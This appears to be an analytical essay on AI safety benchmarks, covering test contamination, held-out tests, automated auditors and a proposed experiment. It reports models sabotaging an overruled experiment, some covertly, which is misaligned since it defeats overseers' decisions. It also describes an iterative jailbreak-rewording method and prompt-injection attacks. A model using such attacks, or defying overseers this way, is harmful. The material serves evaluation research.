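A test made of blunt requests covers only the simplest thing an amateur might try. Testing with popular jailbreaks would be more informative, and their overlap with the training data would matter less than usual. If amateurs keep pasting the same text, a model that has learned to refuse that text is safer against them until a new prompt becomes popular, even if it has learned nothing else.

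**Skilled attackers** write requests for a particular model and reword the ones it refuses. Golchin and Wetter automated this process. When a rewritten request fails, their system uses all the failed versions so far to write another. Within a few rounds, it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time against every model they studied, without access to the models' internal workings. A determined person could easily do the same, and could use a language model to do the rewriting.

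No fixed list of blunt prompts can represent skilled attackers, because they avoid whatever the model has learned to refuse. A high score shows only that the most direct approach will fail, which they may have assumed anyway. Public chat logs are of little help in studying them, because a professional criminal has no reason to use a website that publishes its transcripts, and a filter would probably classify a well-disguised request as ordinary work. Golchin and Wetter's claim about wording is most plausible for skilled attackers, but direct evidence about this group is also the most scarce.

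These people may be a tiny share of users but cause much of the serious harm. A service could therefore refuse nearly all the harmful requests it receives and still help the few people its developer most wants to stop.

### What Anthropic concluded from its refusal scores

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that the model gave a harmless response 99.64% of the time on the ordinary test of single harmful requests, in seven languages. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 99.69%, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 97.95%. Anthropic concluded that the two Opus models performed similarly and that the language of the requests made little difference. It still found this nearly saturated test useful for catching clear declines, which it could then correct during training.

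Shared wording does little to undermine this modest conclusion. If a model began to fail on blunt requests, something would plainly be wrong with it, but passing on them shows much less about the model.

Anthropic made a stronger claim for its harder test, which used less explicit requests, writing that the results demonstrated strong performance "even when attempting to make their intent less explicit". That holds for the mild rewriting described earlier, but may not hold for better disguised requests. The test had 70,000 harmful prompts, enough to make Opus 4.5's lead of 99.28% to 99.18% statistically significant, but Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the answers.

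Anthropic's much smaller review, of about 700 exchanges in which the request could have been innocent or not, revealed more about phrasing. One request asked how to structure contracts with "new, inexperienced models", meaning people, and tested whether Claude would notice possible trafficking. Opus 4.6 explained contract law without first raising a concern, whereas Opus 4.5 asked for more context. Opus 4.6 also began to answer a technical question about firearms that Opus 4.5 had approached more cautiously.

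In another case, the question's phrasing suggested that someone was planning an attack. Opus 4.6 refused, while Opus 4.5 treated it as a question about emergency medicine and answered. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is more cautious when phrasing suggests bad intent but tends to take factual, technical questions at face value.

That is a mild form of what Golchin and Wetter predict, in a model that scored above 99% on both refusal tests. It isn't evidence of serious harm, since Anthropic judged that neither model's answer about contracts was openly harmful, and that the firearms answer was general and easy to find elsewhere. A model also ought to use phrasing as a clue to what someone wants. But these examples show a pattern that is hidden in the average scores. Anthropic found it by closely reading a few hundred answers. It then revised the system prompt and said it would keep looking for improvements.

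### How much refusal scores affect release decisions

Anthropic formally decided which level of protection Opus 4.6 needed based mainly on what the model could do. Separate teams assessed its abilities in biology, hacking and AI research, and another team criticised their findings. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's scaling policy then decided. They had results from automated tests, expert red-teaming, outside assessments, and trials of whether the model helps people with dangerous tasks.

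For these assessments, Anthropic also tested versions of the model from which it had removed the safety training, and it used the highest score that any version achieved. A refusal score would have offered little reassurance here, since the company had deliberately included models that don't refuse. Saturated tests are a problem for measuring abilities as well as refusals. On AI research, the model had reached most of the thresholds below which Anthropic could easily have ruled out a dangerous level of ability, so the company relied mainly on expert judgement and a survey of 16 employees instead.

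Refusal tests still had some influence. Early in training, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts, traced the problem to prompts with images, and reduced it. Anthropic also says that all the testing in the system card informed the release, and a sharp fall in the refusal score would presumably have delayed it.

Expert red-teaming doesn't always provide better evidence than a fixed test. Kaur points out that a failed attack is informative only if the attack would have worked much more often on an unsafe model than on a safe one. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A passive test for a harm that occurs in 0.1% of an unsafe model's answers, and half as often in a safe model's, would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But if the attack breaks 90% of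 both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence either way. Golchin and Wetter's repeated rewriting worked on nearly everything, so it is a poor way to tell which model is safer, though it is good at exposing a common weakness.

Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, show how much static and adaptive test results can differ. Through the API, the model avoided helping with 97.98% of single harmful requests. In a computer-use test, where an outsider tries to hijack the model with planted instructions, an attacker with up to 200 attempts succeeded 57% of the time even with safeguards on, up from 14.3% for Opus 4.7. The two tests measure different dangers, but a reader who saw only the first result would have missed the increase in the second.

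### Whether the scores misled anyone

The Opus 4.6 card gives little support for Golchin and Wetter's argument that developers who trust their own tests are misled. Anthropic knew that its ordinary test was saturated, had built a harder one, and based its most consequential decision on other evidence. Its conclusion about less explicit requests was too broad, but there is no sign that this changed the decision to release. Other developers may rely more on their scores.

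Comparisons between models are a more likely source of error. OpenAI used StrongREJECT scores as part of its public case for o1, although most of o1's apparent lead over Claude on that test came from the automated judge. DeepSeek also used public tests to compare R1 with its competitors. In such comparisons the score is the evidence for the claim, so a flaw in the test matters more.

People outside the companies are the most likely to misread a score. Kaur writes that regulators have begun to treat published safety evaluations as their main evidence for oversight. The 99.64% figure describes single messages, most of them probably from the careless end of the range, and doesn't cover repeated attempts or requests written to deceive. A buyer or an official may still read it as the chance of stopping an attacker. Anthropic provides much of the information needed to interpret the figure correctly,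 but spreads it across a document of more than 200 pages.

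## Which tests remain informative

Developers and outside testers can make a safety test less like the training data in several ways, each of which removes some of the four degrees of overlap described in the first section but leaves others.

| Remedy | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Shared style | Shared scenario structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing matches from training data | Breaks | Sometimes breaks | Leaves | Leaves |
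| Withholding prompts from the model team | Breaks | Mostly breaks | Leaves, unless the writers work differently | Leaves, unless the writers work differently |
| Hidden official prompts beside public practice prompts | Breaks | Mostly breaks | Leaves | Leaves |
| Prompts from real traffic | Mostly breaks | Mostly breaks | Makes it realistic | Makes it realistic |
| Automated auditors | Breaks | Mostly breaks | Partly breaks | Breaks if the plots are new |
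| Tests from another organisation | Mostly breaks | Mostly breaks | Partly breaks | Partly breaks |

### Removing matches from the training data

Developers routinely remove repeated documents from their training data. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.6, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the same step. This deduplication compares training documents with each other, so it does not check for overlap with a test. Decontamination compares training data with test items and deletes the matches. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has a section on decontamination in its chapter on capabilities but none in its chapter on safeguards.

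Decontamination works well on exact copies, as it did for Tulu 3. Filters that look for shared runs of words miss paraphrases, and filters that compare meanings need a similarity threshold. Suppose such a filter scores a prompt and its paraphrase at 0.86, and two different requests about forged invoices at 0.89. Any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase will also treat the two different requests as a match. A developer who sets the threshold low enough to catch every paraphrase will therefore delete many of the examples that teach the model to refuse fraud.

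Shared style remains after filtering because these filters compare texts in pairs, and style is a pattern across the whole collection. For example, half the training prompts and half the test prompts could begin with the same six words even if no training prompt closely resembled any test prompt.

Removing near-copies from the test itself can also leave prompts that share the training data's style. Golchin and Wetter suggest that at least 85% of a well-designed dataset's prompts should be unique, but a test could meet that target even if every prompt were written in that style.

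### Withholding prompts from the model team

Google's *Gemini 2.5* technical report describes "assurance evaluations" that inform release decisions. A group outside the model development team runs them and gives the team high-level findings, but withholds the prompts to prevent overfitting. In its guidance for outside developers, Google contrasts these with development evaluations, which a team runs throughout training to measure the model against its launch criteria.

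Google's guidance also advises developers to vary the length, tone and formulation of test queries, and warns that subtle queries are harder for models to catch than openly adversarial ones. Golchin and Wetter's complaint about the public tests is similar.

Google's newer model cards don't use the term "assurance evaluations" when describing safety testing. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists development evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and ethics reviews, but the list is explicitly incomplete, so Google may still run assurance evaluations. Specialists outside the model team still do the human red teaming and pass on only high-level findings, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

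The content-safety percentages in all three cards come from automated development evaluations. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, scored 1.17 percentage points worse than its predecessor on text policy violations, although a manual review found that nearly all the flagged losses were false alarms or not egregious. The cards report the separate red teams' results only in words, such as "similar or improved safety performance", and the *Gemini 2.5* report also describes its assurance results in words. Outsiders therefore get numbers from the tests most exposed to training and can't check whether the results of the held-out tests differ.

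A held-out test can still resemble a model's training in some respects. Google tested whether an email containing hidden instructions could make Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker. The test used 500 held-out scenarios, each with different invented private data, and three automated methods of writing the hidden instructions. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 against this kind of attack.

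| Method of attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Success against Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic: a second model keeps rewriting the instructions | 68.0% | 40.8% |
| Beam Search: the attack adds random characters and words | 67.2% | 4.2% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning: the attack tries creative scenarios such as role play | 98.4% | 53.6% |

The improvement was uneven across styles of attack, and a reader who saw only the Beam Search result would think the problem nearly solved. All three results come from held-out scenarios, so withholding the details wasn't enough to show the unevenness. It took different styles of attack to show it, though the plot was the same in every test.

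**Hiding the prompts from the developer.** An outsider who tests a closed model normally has to send the prompts to the developer, which could keep them. Contracts and promises not to log the prompts reduce this risk. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical safeguard that Google tried with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The model runs on the prompts inside a secure computing environment, where the tester can't see the model's parameters and Google can't see the prompts. Google therefore can't copy the test prompts, which matters most for sensitive subjects such as hacking. But if the tester writes prompts in the usual blunt style, they may still resemble the model's training data.

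### Hidden official prompts beside public practice prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium, bases the official grades in its AILuminate safety test on hidden prompts and offers developers a separate public set for practice. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets helps detect copying. If a model refuses 97% of the practice prompts but 91% of equally difficult hidden ones, the developer has probably trained it on the practice set or something very close to it.

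The absence of a gap is less informative, because a model that has learned the style common to both sets will do well on both. The practice set is useful to developers only because it resembles the official one. In the formula from the first section, q, the share of prompts with familiar wording, would be about the same for the two sets, so both scores would overstate the model's safety by about the same amount. To detect shared style, MLCommons would need a third set by writers who had seen neither of the others.

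### Prompts from real traffic

Beyer and colleagues suggest searching collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, for harmful requests and for harmless requests that models wrongly refused. They also want more variety in length and grammar, which real conversations supply.

A test built from real traffic may still share wording with the training data, because Anthropic trains on conversations from users who have agreed to this, and Google DeepMind lists user data among its training sources. But by the formula in the first section, shared wording inflates a score only if familiar wording is more common in the test than among attackers' requests. A representative sample of those requests contains familiar and unfamiliar wording in the right proportions, so shared wording doesn't inflate the score even if the model treats the two very differently.

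However, a representative sample of malicious requests is hard to get. Most traffic is harmless, so a developer has to search for malicious requests, and automated filters find the blunt ones most easily. OpenAI's "production benchmarks" instead use difficult conversations in which its existing models responded poorly. This keeps the test from being too easy, but the scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

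Building a test from prompts that an earlier model failed also overstates the next model's improvement, because the earlier model might have passed some of those prompts on a second try. If a model failed at random on 10% of prompts, the same model would pass about 90% of the failed prompts when run again. A fair comparison requires prompts chosen without regard to either model's failures.

OpenAI has also tried "production evaluations", in which a new model writes the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. These conversations contain fewer of the artificial features that let a model recognize a honeypot. The method works less well for agents, because the files, websites and email accounts in the original task may have changed or disappeared.

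Pilot use is another source of natural prompts. Anthropic drew on internal use of Opus 4.6 and on an external pilot whose participants had agreed to have their use analyzed. This is a good way to find mistakes in ordinary work, but pilot participants are unlikely to include many people seeking help with crimes.

### Automated auditors that generate new scenarios

An automated auditor is a language model that plays the user, the colleagues and the tools in a simulated job, and adapts to what the tested model does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used an open-source auditor called Petri in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They thought up a situation in which an agent's failure would cause harm, had Petri simulate it, reviewed the transcripts by hand, and then revised the scenario.

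In one scenario, the tested model works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment, its manager has overruled it, and the experiment is about to run. Petri ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs and openly interfered in eight more. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

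The results for the Claude models show why new scenarios are useful. Claude Opus 4.5 had never misbehaved on Anthropic's older honeypot tests. In the new scenario, it blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Open disobedience is much less worrying than blackmail, but the new scenario revealed a problem when the older tests had stopped showing any.

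Twenty runs per model give only a rough rate. The method Lynch and colleagues use for their margins of error gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 74% for a model with 11 secret interventions in 20 runs, and one that reaches 16% for a model with none. They therefore say that their results are not a broad ranking of models. The runs are also variations on one fixed scenario, so they provide little evidence of how often a model would misbehave in other jobs.

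An auditor avoids exact copies by writing most of the conversation afresh, but its writing has patterns of its own. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that the sabotage scenario might be a test. Because Petri is public, a developer can use it to produce training data as well as tests. Google's own red-teaming system can find thousands of prompts an hour that draw bad answers from Gemini, and the *Gemini 2.5* report credits it with speeding up the creation of both evaluation and training sets. Using one system for both is an efficient way to fix known problems, but the two sets may then share its style.

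### Testing by another company

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A rival's test has a clear advantage because its writers probably didn't write the model's training data. But the two companies may still use the same public datasets and contractors, and have similar ideas about what a harmful request looks like.

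OpenAI cautioned that the exercise could not provide an exact comparison, partly because each company knew its own models much better. That familiarity can distort the results in either direction. A company trains away the failures its tests reveal, so its own models may do unusually well on those tests. But if researchers refine a scenario until one model fails, the scenario may be fitted to that model's weaknesses, which would make a rival's model look better than it should.

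The second problem is that Lynch and colleagues developed their sabotage scenario largely by trying versions on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low failure rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version most likely to make it fail. A fairer exchange would have each company put equal effort into developing scenarios on both companies' models, then test the models on scenarios not used in that development.

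### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test can lose its value even if nobody leaks a prompt, because choosing a model by its score favors models that did well by chance. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would refuse 90% of harmful requests in the long run. The developer tests them all on the same 500 hidden prompts and releases the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 92.5% on average. On fresh prompts, the released model would average 90%.

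That effect is modest, and it is smaller still if the versions tend to fail on the same prompts. Feedback in words can do more damage. Suppose the outside group tells the model team that the model complies when a harmful request looks like office paperwork, and the team then writes 5,000 training examples in that style. The training data now shares the test's style, even though the team has never seen a test prompt.

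The team was right to act on the finding, but the test has become a development test, at least for paperwork, and someone needs to write a new one. This happens faster when the feedback is more detailed. The *Gemini 2.5* report mentions that prompts combining images and text led to more violations than other types of input. The team can use a finding that general to decide where to work without learning how the prompts are written.

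Reusing a test does no harm if its results don't influence training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says the company reused the standard refusal test from its Grok 4 card, which makes it easier to compare the two models. Reuse becomes a problem if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the test.

Replacing a test's prompts makes it informative again, but makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Google updates its datasets as risks change, and acknowledges that this makes strict comparison between model families difficult. The obvious solution is to run the old model on the new prompts too. Google DeepMind seems to do this, since in its newer model cards it reports each model's change from a predecessor and warns readers not to compare the figures with those in earlier cards.

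Another solution is to choose in advance which prompts will become less informative through repeated use. Researchers would do everyday development with the small fixed subset that Beyer and colleagues recommend, and run the full test only for their main claims. Beyer and colleagues see a risk that reviewers will start to accept results from the subset, leaving researchers little reason to run the full test.

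### What ImageNet suggests about reused tests

The best-known study of wear from repeated testing found less damage than one might expect. Researchers had compared image-recognition programs on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking stayed much the same.

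Programs that scored higher on the old test led by slightly more on the new one. If years of reuse had caused the fall in scores, recent programs should have lost some of their lead on the new images, because their designers had the most opportunity to adapt to the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that reuse explained little of the fall.

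As an argument against their own position, Beyer and colleagues mention the related result that improvements in the design of image-recognition programs often hold up when the data changes. Both results suggest that a flawed test can still guide research.

The comparison with safety tests is imperfect. ImageNet researchers mostly trained on the same official images, so familiarity helped every program about equally. Safety developers choose their own training data, and one may train on test-like prompts while another avoids them. Anthropic did the first with Sonnet 4.5 and the second with Opus 4.5. Recht and colleagues also copied the original procedure, so they measured performance on new items of the same kind, and nobody chose photographs to fool the programs.

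In Golchin and Wetter's results, unlike ImageNet's, the order of the ten models on the original prompts was a poor predictor of their order on the reworded ones. Some of the reordering is noise. On AdvBench, the original scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 differed by only five prompts out of 207, which is too few to rank them. But noise probably doesn't explain Grok 4's move from last place to the middle on HarmBench.

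An error that shifts all models' scores equally doesn't affect comparisons between them, but it can change the decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose release requires a model to refuse at least 90% of test prompts, and two models refuse 97% and 94% in a familiar test but 85% and 82% in a fresh one. The first model leads by 3 points in both tests, but both models pass the familiar test and fail the fresh one.

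Google DeepMind's model cards, for example, report that its models met the required launch thresholds for child safety. To decide whether a model meets a fixed threshold like this, a developer needs to estimate the true rate on the requests people will send, and the ImageNet result gives no reason to think that a familiar test provides that estimate. A familiar test may be good enough for comparing models if they had similar exposure to its style, but buyers usually can't check whether they did.

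### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Golchin and Wetter changed the prompts and left the models alone. To isolate familiarity, researchers would also have to change the training. They could proceed as follows:

1. Choose an existing test and describe its style, including its typical openings, length and vocabulary.
2. Take a capable model that has had no safety training and make two copies. Train one on refusal examples in the test's style and the other on examples in a different style. Both training sets should cover the same harms, be equally uniform, and contain the same number of examples, with answers of the same quality and the same harmless prompts.
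3. Write 1,000 new harmful requests, each in two wordings. The familiar wording follows the test's style, and the unfamiliar wording follows a style found in neither training set. Both versions keep the same purpose, detail and real-world setting.
4. Write 1,000 harmless requests on the same subjects, also in both wordings.
5. Have people who don't know the purpose of the experiment check that the two versions of each request ask for the same thing.
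6. Have other people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them or how the request was worded. They would need to know only what the request was for.

The numbers below are invented, and show the percentage of requests that each copy refuses.

| Copy of the model | Harmful, familiar wording | Harmful, unfamiliar wording | Harmless, familiar wording | Harmless, unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
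| Trained on the test's style | 96% | 71% | 15% | 4% |
| Trained on another style | 84% | 73% | 5% | 4% |

The first copy refuses 25 points more of the harmful requests in familiar wording than in unfamiliar wording. But the second copy shows a gap of 11 points, although it never trained on either style. The test's wording may simply make harm easier to recognise, perhaps because it is blunter. The effect of familiarity is the difference between the two gaps:

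(96 − 71) − (84 − 73) = 25 − 11 = 14 percentage points

The existing test would have shown the first copy beating the second by 12 points. In the unfamiliar wording, it does slightly worse.

The same calculation for the harmless requests gives (15 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 10 points. Familiar wording makes the first copy refuse more whether or not the request is harmful, so it has learned to react to the style. If the harmless figure had been close to zero, the training would have made the model better at recognising harm in one style of writing, which is a narrower fault. Percentages near 0 can't fall much and those near 100 can't rise much, so researchers should also repeat the comparison in log-odds.

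The experiment needs to be fairly large. With 1,000 independent requests in each cell, the margin of error for the 14-point effect is about 4.7 points. With 150, it would be about 12 points, nearly as large as the effect. Using the same requests in every cell should reduce these margins somewhat. The researchers should also train several copies of the model on each dataset, since two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

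The wording view predicts a large effect, and the meaning view predicts a small one, at least for a capable model trained by a modern method. The measurement view predicts that the result will depend on the grader, which the researchers could check by having several automated judges score the same answers. They could also add a third copy of the model, trained to reason about safety policies, to test whether the newer methods make a difference.

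A result from an open model wouldn't automatically apply to Claude or ChatGPT, whose safety training is larger and more varied. Companies could run the experiment on their own models, using their internal tests to define the familiar style. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar by training copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on test-like data and on very different data. The new experiment would mainly add matched wordings, harmless controls and human judges. It would estimate only how the model responds to each kind of wording. To predict how often the model refuses real attackers, a company would also need to know how those attackers write.
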